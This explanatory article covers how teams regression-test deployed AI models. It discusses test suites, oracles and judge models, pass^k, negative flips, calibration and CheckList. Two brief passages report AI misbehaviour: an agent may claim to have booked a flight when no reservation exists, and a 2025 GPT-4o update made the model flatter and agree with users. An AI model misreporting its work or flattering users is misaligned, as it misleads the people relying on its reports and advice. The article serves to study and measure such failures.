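# Testing the reliability of deployed AI models: what test frameworks measure and how they are validated

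## What a test framework for deployed AI models does

An AI model in commercial use rarely stays the same after release. Engineers retrain it, rewrite its instructions, move it to cheaper hardware or connect it to new software, and any of these changes can unintentionally make its answers worse. A test framework is the software and procedure a team uses to look for such declines. The team keeps a fixed set of test cases, reruns them after each change and compares the new results with the old.

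These frameworks test classifiers, which assign an input to one of a set of labels ("fraud" or "not fraud"), and language models, which generate text. They also test agents, which are language models that act through other software, for example by issuing a refund or editing a file.

### The deployed system and what changes it

Users interact with a deployed system, which includes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and everything else that shapes its output in use, such as prompts, settings, product software and serving hardware. A version is one fixed configuration of that system, so changing any part makes a new version, even if the weights stay the same. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and found that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system.

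The most obvious changes are to the weights. Some companies retrain their models automatically as new data arrive. Others fine-tune a model (train it further on narrower material), merge it with another, or replace it with a newer release. *ReCatcher* (2025), a framework for testing models that write Python code, found declines in performance after fine-tuning, merging and replacement. Merging with a general-purpose model lowered performance by up to 18% on measures such as logical correctness. GPT-4o did up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo at handling missing declarations and imports.

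Compression also changes the weights, usually by storing them with fewer bits so that the model runs faster and costs less. Some speed-ups that are lossless in theory still change the output. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) traces this to rounding. In computer arithmetic, (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c), so changing the order of operations introduces small errors that build up through the computation.

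A deployed AI system can get worse even when its model's weights don't change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such cases from March and April 2026 in its coding agent. Engineers lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers. A faulty caching change then discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn of some sessions. Engineers also added an instruction to keep text short to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop from that addition. Faults in the infrastructure that serves the model can also degrade its answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a routing error affected 16% of requests to one Claude model in its worst hour, while a server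 misconfiguration and a compiler bug degraded other answers.

Companies that rent a model from a provider may not know when it has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026) describes hosted models that are updated without an explicit change of version. In an early example, *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) compared successive models that OpenAI offered under the single name "gpt-3.5-turbo" on 1,000 online comments, some of them toxic. Between the March and June 2023 models, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a plain instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when two worked examples were added to the prompt. Because the update's effect depended on the prompt, there is good reason to treat prompt and weights as parts of one version.

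Users' behavior can also change. After withdrawing a GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people were seeking deeply personal advice from ChatGPT far more than they had a year earlier. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use.

### What carries over from ordinary software

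Software engineers have long used regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after each modification to see whether anything that used to work has stopped working. NASA's *R076*, an entry in the agency's software engineering handbook, explains that this is necessary because parts of a program depend on one another, so a small repair in one module can break another that nobody touched. The handbook also lists updates to third-party components and hardware as occasions for retesting. An international testing standard's definition, reproduced in the glossary of the testing company imbus, likewise covers changes to a program's "operational environment". The idea therefore extends easily to serving hardware and rented models.

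Engineers at Google run tests before accepting a code change and again before deciding on a release (Micco, 2016, *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*). They can rely on the results because a test that passed yesterday and fails today is a strong signal that something is newly wrong with the code (Listfield, 2017, *Where do our flaky tests come from?*). The signal is much weaker for AI models because three assumptions behind it do not hold.

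Ordinary tests check for one correct output per input. According to *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), such strict checks are nearly impossible for language-model applications. A classifier often has a single right label for each input, but a complaint about a late parcel has many acceptable replies. Even a carefully written rule can reject a good answer. In a flight-booking test described in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the model Opus 4.5 was marked as failing after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

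A framework therefore needs an oracle, which is the rule, program, person or model that decides whether an output is correct. A language model used as an oracle is called a judge model. When nobody can state the right answer, testers may use a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input is altered in a known way. For example, rewording a refund request should not change the amount refunded.

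Ordinary tests also depend on getting the same output on every run. Ziftci and Cavalcanti of Google call this a key assumption of regression testing, and they treat "flaky" tests, which both pass and fail on identical code, as faults to find and fix. A language model's output varies partly by design, because the software usually picks each next piece of text with some randomness. Ma and colleagues note that outputs can differ even when that randomness is set to zero. Agents also vary in which tools they call and in what order. A test case can therefore pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday without any change to the system, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, and the resulting differences in score are noise.

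The last assumption, that any failed case is a bug to fix, doesn't hold for machine-learning models, which make some mistakes even when they work as intended. An update usually corrects some answers and makes others wrong. A case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is called a negative flip, and Ma and colleagues found that 10.9% of individual predictions were negative flips across the updates they studied. They concluded that treating every case as its own pass-or-fail test would be unworkable, but that one average over the whole dataset would be too coarse to show a developer what to repair. They propose testing slices, which are subsets of cases that share a feature, such as a language or a topic. A slice fails only if its score changes by more than a chosen threshold. *CASPER* (2026) also uses slices and aims to find useful ones automatically.

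Ma and colleagues' percentages come from one task and five models that are now old, so they are a poor guide to how often current systems regress. The argument for slices does not depend on those percentages, only on the fact that updates make some answers better and others worse, and that the losses may cluster. A regression in an AI model is a real loss of quality from one version to the next, whether on a case, a slice or the whole suite, so a single failed case is at most a reason to investigate.

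### From a release checklist to agents

Google engineers drew up a checklist for testing deployed machine learning systems before language models became common products. Sculley presented it at a 2016 workshop as *What's your ML Test Score?*, and Breck, Cai and colleagues published the full version, *The ML Test Score*, in 2017. It lists 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the results, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so thorough work on the model cannot make up for neglected monitoring. A score of zero means the system is "more of a research project than a productionized system", and a score above five is exceptional.

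In interviews with 36 teams at Google, no test on the list had been adopted by more than 80% of the teams. One of the least common tests checked that the model receives the same input values in use as it did in training, although mismatches had caused production problems for many teams. Google had an unusually strong testing culture, so adoption across the industry was probably lower at the time.

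Much of the checklist assumes that a team trains its own model on its own data. With language models, a developer can instead write a prompt for a rented model and get the equivalent of a purpose-built classifier, but can't inspect the training data or control the next update. Agents have since expanded the scope of testing further. An early language-model test consisted of a prompt, a response and a rule for grading the response. An agent test may span many turns and end with a check on a database, because an agent can report that it booked a flight when no reservation exists.

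Agents have also made the difference between reliability and average capability clearer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to altered conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, which it defines as limits on how much harm a failure does. Two models with the same average success rate can differ on all four. Suppose two customer-service models each resolve 80% of requests, but only one always fails on the same kinds of request. The company can pass those requests to its staff, but it cannot plan around the other model's failures, which have no pattern. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the paper found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

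Reliability tests leave out deliberate attacks. An attacker searches for the rare input that breaks a model, whereas a reliability test measures how the model copes with ordinary requests and accidental faults. Separating the two is useful because a model can do well against attacks and badly on reliability tests, or the reverse. Before the 2025 GPT-4o update, the safety evaluations that could block a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and no launch evaluation tracked sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with the user. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic towards users who were not attacking it.

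### One cycle of a framework

Suppose a company's customer-service model answers questions about orders and issues refunds. The company has 1,000 fixed test cases and wants to replace the current version of the model with a new one.

The cycle begins with choosing cases for the test suite, a stored set of inputs, each with a rule for judging the output. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact, frozen suite that covers core workflows and past failures, to be rerun whenever the model, the prompt templates, the retrieval ranking or the main body of documents changes. The suite is frozen because scores on new cases cannot be compared with scores on old ones. Anthropic suggests that a young project start with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures, a small number that can suffice because early changes tend to have large effects.

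Software called a test harness then runs the suite. It feeds each case to the version under test, supplies any tools or simulated customers the case requires, and records what happens. Agent developers also use "harness" for the code that lets a model call tools, but that code is part of the deployed system being tested.

Scoring comes next, and a single case may need several checks. In an example refund case from Anthropic's guide, a program checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the refund did not exceed 100, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. A judge model assesses whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and followed the company's policy. The team must decide beforehand whether passing a case requires every check to succeed or only a high enough weighted total.

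The framework then compares the results with the baseline, the stored results of the version in use. In the example, the version in use passed 800 of the 1,000 cases (80.0%) and the new version passed 782 (78.2%), a drop of 1.8 percentage points.

A release gate turns that comparison into a decision to ship, hold or withdraw the new version. Breck and colleagues advise setting both an absolute limit and a limit on change since the last release, and applying both to important slices. The two limits can give different results. For example, the new version passes if the company requires a score of at least 75%, but fails if it forbids a fall of more than one point. They also advise sending a version that passes only a small share of live traffic at first, which engineers call a canary release, and keeping the old version ready to return.

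Last, the team records the outcome. *CTML* (Ahmed, 2026), a design for continuous testing of machine-learning systems, keeps detailed logs and measurements from every run in a permanent store. These records can reveal a slow decline that no single comparison would show. For example, ten updates that each lose half a point would all pass a one-point limit but together lower the score by five points.

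The record should also keep the verdict on each case, because the two totals don't show which cases changed. The new customer-service version may have failed 18 cases that the old one passed and fixed none, or failed 118 and fixed 100. The old version might also not score 80.0% again if it were run a second time, so it is still unclear whether the model got worse.

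## What is measured within a version and between versions

The customer-service model's two results, 80.0% for the old version and 78.2% for the new one, are average accuracies. To compute one, the framework scores each case 1 if the oracle accepts the output and 0 if it does not, then divides the sum of the scores by the number of cases, N:

accuracy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

An average is easy to compare with a release limit. But it counts a clumsy sentence and a wrongly paid refund as equal failures.

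The average also depends on what counts as success. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four current models on 50 simulated banking tasks. In half of the tasks the agent worked from a single assignment, and in the other half it dealt with a simulated employee who could change the instructions. Each model attempted each task eight times. On the single-assignment tasks, Gemini 4 Argon scored above Claude Opus 5.5 when unfinished work could earn partial credit (0.513 against 0.438) but below it when only complete work counted (38.5% against 42.0%). With so few tasks, neither gap is large enough to rank the two models. But a team that changed its scoring rule between releases could mistake such a reversal for a change in the model.

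### Slice accuracy

Slice accuracy is the same calculation restricted to the cases in one slice, S:

accuracy(S) = (number of cases in S that the version gets right) / (number of cases in S)

If slices don't overlap, overall accuracy is the average of their accuracies weighted by size, so accuracy on a small slice can fall sharply with little effect on the overall figure. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 customer-service cases are in Portuguese, and accuracy on them falls from 80% to 40%. The model then gets 20 fewer of them right, which lowers overall accuracy by two percentage points, and 20 gains among the other 950 cases would offset that drop.

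In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) trained a model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then retrained it on a larger dataset in which they had deliberately reversed the labels of some reviews containing the word "comedy". When they reversed between 40% and 47% of those labels, the new model did better on both positive and negative reviews but worse on comedies. A team that compared scores only by label would have missed this decline. Testing by group reveals losses only in the groups that testers have defined, and dividing the tests more finely leaves fewer cases in each group, which makes the scores noisier.

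### Success on every run

One run per case cannot separate a task the model always completes from one it completes four times in five. Testers therefore repeat each case and measure consistency. The usual measure for agents is pass^k, the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. Rupawalla credits it to τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. If the runs are independent and task i succeeds with probability pᵢ, then

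pass^k = (p₁^k + p₂^k + … + p_N^k) / N

Two versions that both average 90% can have different chances of succeeding eight times in a row on a task. If the first succeeds 90% of the time on every task, its chance is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If the second always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest, its average chance is (1 + 0.8⁸) / 2, or 58%. For a given average, pass^k is lowest when failures are spread evenly across tasks and rises as they concentrate on a few.

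The true value of pᵢ is unknown, so testers estimate a task's pass^k from n runs. If c of those runs succeeded, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. With seven successes in eight runs, the estimate is 21/28, or 75%, for pass^2 and zero for pass^8.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compares the two. A programmer who can check several drafts and keep the best may care most about pass@k, whereas a company whose agent issues refunds without review needs pass^k. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), many scores for current coding agents fell by a factor of two to three from pass@3 to pass^3.

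The results from Rupawalla show how much an average can hide. Every figure below counts only fully completed tasks.

| Model | Single assignment: average | Single assignment: pass^8 | With employee: average | With employee: pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0% | 36.5% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 24% | 44.0% | 8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 32% | 42.5% | 20% |

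Gemini and Opus have similar averages on the single assignments, but Opus completed six of the 25 tasks on all eight attempts and Gemini completed none on all eight. Since one task is worth four points of pass^8, small differences in those columns mean little. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, found the same pattern on 73 tasks. qwen3.7-max and gemini-3.5-flash succeeded on 58.9% and 59.4% of runs, but their pass^3 scores were 50.7% and 42.5%. The failures were often not due to a missing ability, since for ten of the 12 models, more than half of the steps omitted in failed runs were steps the same model carried out in another run of the same task.

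Past results give the chance of success on future runs only if the runs are independent and the configuration stays fixed. Eight runs made on one afternoon may not be independent, because a server fault or an overloaded tool could affect them all. A low pass^k does not show whether the model is inconsistent or simply weak.

### Separating reliability from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University designed twelve metrics meant to be independent of accuracy. To measure consistency of outcome, they run each task five times, calculate its observed success rate p, and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and an even split would score 0. A task that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. The formula in the preprint overestimated the spread between runs, so every task with mixed results scored 0. According to Princeton's *AI Agent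 Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard of the scores, four readers independently reported the mistake and the team corrected it.

An agent can score well on outcome consistency by failing consistently. The least accurate agent on the dashboard succeeded on 16.7% of tasks but scored 0.80, higher than ten of the other 14 agents. The metric needs to be reported alongside accuracy or pass^k, because an agent that never completed a task would get a perfect score.

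Three other consistency metrics measure how similar the mix of actions is between runs, how similar their order is, and how much the cost varies. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. The researchers measure robustness by dividing accuracy under altered conditions, such as reworded instructions or failing tools, by accuracy under normal conditions. Most models coped well with failing tools, but rewording the instructions caused marked drops in accuracy for some.

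Consistency depends as much on the task as on the model. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended research questions. A public benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how consistent a model will be in a company's own product.

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models are also more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found the stronger model more consistent. It compares two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, on diagnosing the root causes of faults, with three passes over each case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved in some passes and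 not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. This comparison covers one pair of models on one kind of work, though Sol also had the best pass^8 in both halves of Bank-World. The relationship probably varies with the task, so a team switching to a stronger model should measure consistency again.

Consistency is not always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a brainstorming tool would work poorly if it produced the same ideas every time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) applies their four dimensions of reliability to classifiers as well as agents, and adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory.

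### Calibration and the cost of failure

Some companies let a model act alone when it is confident and send the remaining cases to staff. This works only if the confidence means something. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. To measure calibration, testers sort the cases into bins by confidence and compute

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

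Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that reports bugs with 90% confidence but is right only 55% of the time. A team that automatically blocked code changes based on those warnings would hold up dozens of good changes. An update could cause this problem without changing accuracy, so calibration is worth comparing between versions wherever a system acts on a confidence threshold.

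A model's confidence can be well calibrated without showing which answers are wrong. If the customer-service model reported 80% confidence on all 1,000 cases and got 800 right, its calibration error would be zero, but staff could not tell which 200 to check. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so a value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 or 0), reflects both calibration and discrimination.

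On τ-bench, Princeton's *GPT-5.5* page lists the model's scores as 0.89 for calibration (one minus the error) and 0.72 for discrimination. The much older Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.33 and 0.41, so its confidence was a misleading guide to its failures. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination on GAIA had not. They measured confidence by asking each agent to rate itself from 0 to 100 after finishing, because typical users of commercial models cannot inspect the internal probabilities.

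To account for the harm failures do, the same team computes a safety score:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of violations)

GPT-5.5 broke at least one rule, such as the requirement to charge the right amount, in 6.4% of cases, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its safety score is therefore 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters. Their safety score has the same weakness, since an agent that caused a catastrophe in 1% of cases would still score 0.99. They advise treating any deterioration in safety as a hard limit, which is more useful than the score alone for deciding whether to release a model.

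### Counting what changed

Averages for two versions show the net change. To see what lies behind it, the framework matches the verdicts case by case. The customer-service company's records give this table:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 22 | 178 | 200 |
| Total | 782 | 218 | 1,000 |

The update caused 40 negative flips and 22 gains across 1,000 cases, so accuracy changed by (22 − 40) / 1,000, or −1.8 percentage points. It takes a statistical test to judge whether the gap between 40 and 22 is larger than chance would produce.

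The negative flip rate, which measures how often a new version gets wrong what the old version got right, is defined in two ways. If the old version got 800 of 1,000 cases right and the new version gets 40 of those 800 wrong, there are 40 negative flips. Ma and colleagues divided the flips by all cases, which gives 40 / 1,000, or 4.0%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the cases the old version got right, which gives 40 / 800, or 5.0%. A release gate set at 4.5% would pass the new version under the first definition and block it under the second.

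Negative flips, questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one did not, can be reported as a share of all questions or of those the old version answered correctly. The two rates differ more when the old version is weak. When Sheng and Lu replaced Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, they recorded 365 negative flips. These were 12.2% of all the questions but 29.3% of the 1,245 that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. A report should state which rate it uses.

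Both rates ignore the 178 cases that neither version got right, even though the new version's errors may be worse. For example, the old version might have wrongly refused a refund that the new version sends to the wrong person. A flip between single runs of the two versions may also be noise, so measures such as Cacioli's Reliable Change Index use repeated runs.

### From backward compatibility to negative flips

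These counts are based on the idea of backward compatibility in ordinary software, where an update is backward compatible if whatever relied on the old version still works. Srivastava and colleagues credit Bansal and colleagues with applying the idea to machine learning. Bansal's team studied people working with an AI model and observed that a more accurate update can still break the expectations those people have formed of the model. Srivastava's team extended the idea to pipelines, in which one model's output feeds other software, and proposed measuring two scores at each update.

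Backward trust compatibility is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example it is 760 / 800, or 95%, which is 100% minus the 5.0% flip rate. Backward error compatibility is the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made. In the example it is 178 / 218, or 82%. The remaining 18% of errors are new, so staff and software have had no chance to adapt to them. Backward error compatibility matters most for very accurate models, because such a model can keep nearly all of the old version's correct answers even when most of its own errors are new.

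Srivastava and colleagues also found flips between models trained on identical data. They trained 25 pairs of simple credit-risk models, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Both models in a pair averaged 70.5% accuracy, yet the second got wrong 5.5% of the cases that the first got right. A team that retrains its model should measure this baseline rate before setting a limit on flips, because a limit of zero would block almost every release.

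In 2021, Yan and colleagues addressed the problem for image models in *Positive-Congruent Training*. Xie and colleagues followed with *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, which Sheng and Lu credit with introducing the concept of negative flips for updates to language models.

### Predicting which cases will flip

Counting flips requires correct answers, which live requests don't come with. Sheng and Lu asked whether signals available while a model is running could identify the cases likely to flip, so that a company could send those cases to a person or back to the old version.

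The study covered six updates: Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 7B v0.2 to v0.3, Gemma 1.1 to 2, and Llama 2 to 3. It treated the last as a boundary case because Llama 3 was so much stronger than Llama 2. The six benchmarks were MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple choice), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (programming). Each model always generated the most probable next token, so the answers were reproducible.

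Some of the signals come from a single version:

- confidence, the probability the model gives to its answer
- logit margin, the gap between its two highest-scoring options
- attention entropy, how widely it spreads its attention over the input.

Others compare the two versions on the same case:

- output divergence, how far their probabilities for the answer options differ
- likelihood drift, how much more probable one version finds a given answer than the other does
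- token-level divergence, how far their predictions differ at each step of an answer
- representation drift, how far their internal states differ on the same text.

A signal can look useful merely because it repeats information that confidence already provides. Sheng and Lu therefore fitted a simple statistical model that predicted flips from the new version's confidence, added one other signal at a time, and measured the improvement. They scored the predictions by the probability that a randomly chosen flip ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen case that stayed correct, so 0.5 is again chance.

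Confidence worked best on multiple choice, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, and the other single-version signals rarely improved on it. Output divergence raised the score, but it measures the flip almost directly, because any change from a correct old choice is an error. On MATH, likelihood drift and token-level divergence gave clear gains for three of the five main updates. They helped most often on programming, though not reliably. On HumanEval, adding likelihood drift raised the score by 0.215 for the Gemma update and lowered it by 0.112 for the Mistral update. Combining several signals seldom beat the best single one.

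Sheng and Lu hypothesize that confidence summarizes a multiple-choice answer well because the answer depends on one decision, while a program written fluently and with high confidence throughout can still fail because of one line. Difficulty does not fully explain the flips, since the old version's low confidence predicted them well on MMLU-Pro but only at close to chance on HumanEval. The programming results are fragile because each update produced only 10 to 17 flips on HumanEval.

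Prediction was also harder under realistic conditions. The main test used only cases the old version had answered correctly, which a company can't identify in live traffic. When Sheng and Lu included every case, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. They then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version, using three combinations of update and benchmark. The cross-version signals caught 27% to 31% of the flips, but accuracy clearly rose in only one of the three, because reverting also discarded correct new answers.

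All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and none used a separate reasoning phase. Computing most of the signals requires access to a model's internals, which a company that rents its model through an online service does not have. For those companies, and probably for users of much larger models, rerunning labeled cases is still the more dependable way to find flips.

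### Quality beyond a correct answer

A new version of a model can keep every correct answer and still be worse in other respects. *ReCatcher* compares the Python code of two models in three ways. It runs unit tests to check the logic. It uses Pylint, a program that inspects code without running it, to find syntax errors, missing imports, confusing names and needless branches, and a separate tool to find duplication. It also measures how much time and memory the code uses.

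The largest losses varied across aspects of code quality. Correctness and import handling suffered, as described earlier, and fine-tuning on other programming languages increased syntax errors by up to 12%. GPT-4o-mini's code did up to 80% worse than GPT-4o's on execution time, a loss that unit tests for correctness would have missed. Readability and maintainability stayed fairly stable. The percentages are the worst results found, not typical ones, and the models are now old. Developers of other products can likewise list the qualities their users depend on, such as speed, cost or tone, and compare each one separately.

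### Whether a flip is a harm in itself

If an update fixes 60 cases and breaks 40, the average customer is better off, but it is less clear whether the 40 broken cases should count against the update.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that tests should compare versions of a model, because other people and programs adapt to its behavior. They simulated a company that reads receipts with a supplier's character-recognition model and detects fraud by checking them against a list of fake names such as "Nlke". Retraining the model on a larger dataset with deliberately mislabeled characters raised its average accuracy from 64% to 77%. But accuracy on the digit zero fell from 89% to 10%, and the estimated chance of misreading "Nlke", and so missing the fraud, rose from 55% to 86%.

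They also concede that test sets may contain examples that rarely occur in use, and that it may be worth giving up compatibility for accuracy where the stakes are low. The flips caused by a new random seed support this view, since a strict rule against flips would also block real improvements. However, accuracy and compatibility do not always conflict. In one experiment with noisy image labels, Srivastava and colleagues improved both by adding a training penalty for errors on cases the old model had got right.

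The disagreement depends largely on whether anyone relies on the old answers. For customers who contact the company only once, a new error is as bad as an old one. A new error does more harm than a familiar one when it affects a returning customer, a program that processes the replies, or an employee who has learned when to trust the model. Rabanser and colleagues regard human review as a backstop that makes moderate reliability acceptable. This backstop is weaker for negative flips, which are errors on cases the model used to get right, because reviewers check most carefully where it used to fail.

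## How a test suite is built

The significance of the customer-service model's 40 negative flips depends on which requests they were and whether the oracle judged the answers correctly. Both depend on choices the company made when it built the suite. A suite with no Portuguese messages cannot show a decline in the model's performance on them, and a badly written rule can mark a good answer as a failure.

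### Where the cases come from

Written requirements are the most direct source of test cases. If company policy lets the model refund up to $100 without approval, the team can write requests for $99, $100 and $101 and state what should happen to each. Anthropic also suggests writing test cases for whatever developers already check by hand before a release. Requirements can cover rare situations that matter, but they leave out anything nobody anticipated, and developers tend to write requests more clearly than customers do.

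A suite also needs cases where the model should not take the action being tested. A model that refunds everyone would get a perfect score on a suite made up only of valid refund claims. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included both questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

Past failures come from the bug tracker and the support queue. They reflect real use, but Anthropic warns that user feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed toward severe problems. Customers who receive too large a refund may never report it. A request may also enter the suite by chance, because the old version fails it one time in ten and happened to fail when it was recorded. The next version will probably pass it and seem to have improved, even if nothing has changed. Running each candidate case several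 times on the old version before adding it shows how often that version fails it.

A test suite sampled from production traffic reflects how customers write and how often they make each kind of request. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes such a suite at the video-editing company Descript. It replays real user projects and reports quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours after each model change. However, a random sample of 1,000 cases would contain only about one request of a type that makes up 0.1% of traffic. A team can deliberately include more rare requests, but the suite's average then estimates accuracy on live traffic only if the team weights the cases to match.

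Recorded conversations are harder to reuse than single requests. The customer's second message replied to the old version, and it may make no sense if the new version asks a different question. Testers often use a second language model to play the customer instead, and that model must also stay fixed between runs.

A template generates many test cases from one sentence pattern. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested sentiment classifiers, which label text as positive, negative or neutral, with the pattern "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}". Three negations, ten verbs and 20 things would give 600 sentences, enough to reveal a model that classifies "didn't love" correctly but not "can't say I love". These sentences are near copies of one another, so they provide much less evidence than 600 messages from different customers. They would also dominate an overall average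 if the team combined them with its other tests.

Language models can also write test cases. Ribeiro and colleagues used one to fill the gap in "I really {mask} the flight", and it produced verbs such as "enjoyed", "liked" and "regret" for a person to sort. Because such models produce likely words, their cases may contain too few misspellings, regional expressions and strange requests. If the model that writes the cases is also the one being tested, the suite may leave out the inputs it handles badly. Tagging each case with its source lets a team see whether a score changed on real requests or only on invented ones.

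### Deciding whether an output is correct

Testers face the oracle problem when they have no dependable way to tell whether a system's output is right. The simplest oracle, or means of checking an output, is an exact match with a stored answer. This works for a classifier's labels and for order numbers, but it rejects correct answers that differ only in form. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, the expected answer to one question was "96.124991…", and the grader marked "96.12" wrong. Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, then 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and loosened the code through which the model used its tools.

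Executable checks run code and inspect the result. For generated code, the harness runs unit tests. For the customer-service model, it can query the database to check that the refund exists and has the right amount. Anthropic advises checking this final state rather than the exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designer did not foresee. But some steps are required whatever the outcome, so a model that refunds the right customer without verifying who was asking still fails.

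A metamorphic relation avoids the need for a known answer by comparing two outputs. Let f(x) be the model's output for input x, and let T be an alteration of the input. An invariance relation requires

f(T(x)) = f(x)

and a directional relation, for outputs that are numbers, requires for example

f(T(x)) ≥ f(x).

These relations test consistency, which is weaker than correctness. A model that refuses every refund request, for example, satisfies any invariance relation about refunds. The alteration can also change the meaning by accident, as when a simulated typo turns one real word into another. If the model's answers to the same input vary from run to run, that variation can produce apparent violations that T did not cause.

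Judge models score the remaining qualities, such as the clarity or empathy of a reply. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each quality, giving each one a structured rubric, and allowing it to answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. The team should check a judge's scores against those of human experts before relying on them. It should also keep the judge's version fixed, since otherwise a change in score could come from the judge rather than the model being tested.

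Anthropic recommends grading with fixed rules where possible, judge models where necessary, and human reviewers sparingly. Whichever method a team uses, Anthropic proposes that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a case, and that the team should store a reference solution that passes every check, to show that the task is possible. Anthropic finds that a task is usually broken when a strong current model fails it in all of many attempts.

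### CheckList and tests of behavior

*Beyond Accuracy*, by Ribeiro and colleagues, introduced CheckList, a method and software tool that combines several of these ideas. It borrows from black-box testing, in which engineers test a program through its inputs and outputs without looking inside. Testers fill in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation, names, typos or the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test.

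A minimum functionality test is a set of simple, labeled inputs that test one capability. To test negation, the customer-service company could use the template "I don't want a refund for the {item}, I just want to know when it will arrive". The model passes if it gives the delivery date and issues no refund.

An invariance test changes an input detail that should not affect the model's output. The company could take a real refund request and change the customer's city from Leeds to Bristol, and the refund should stay the same. Changing Leeds to Lisbon would make a poor test, because customers' legal rights may differ between the UK and Portugal.

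A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction. If a customer reports two broken cups instead of one, the refund should not fall. Invariance and directional tests compare outputs with each other, not with a correct answer, so both can run on unlabeled live requests.

In 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test commercial sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the three failed 90% to 100% of the time. BERT, a research model, correctly labeled 91.5% of the examples containing a negation in a set of film reviews but failed 85% of the time on sentences like the one about the plane. Real reviews can contain other clues to the writer's opinion, so a model may label them correctly without handling the negation. The failure rates are too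 old to describe current models, but a model can still do well on a broad test set and badly on a narrow one.

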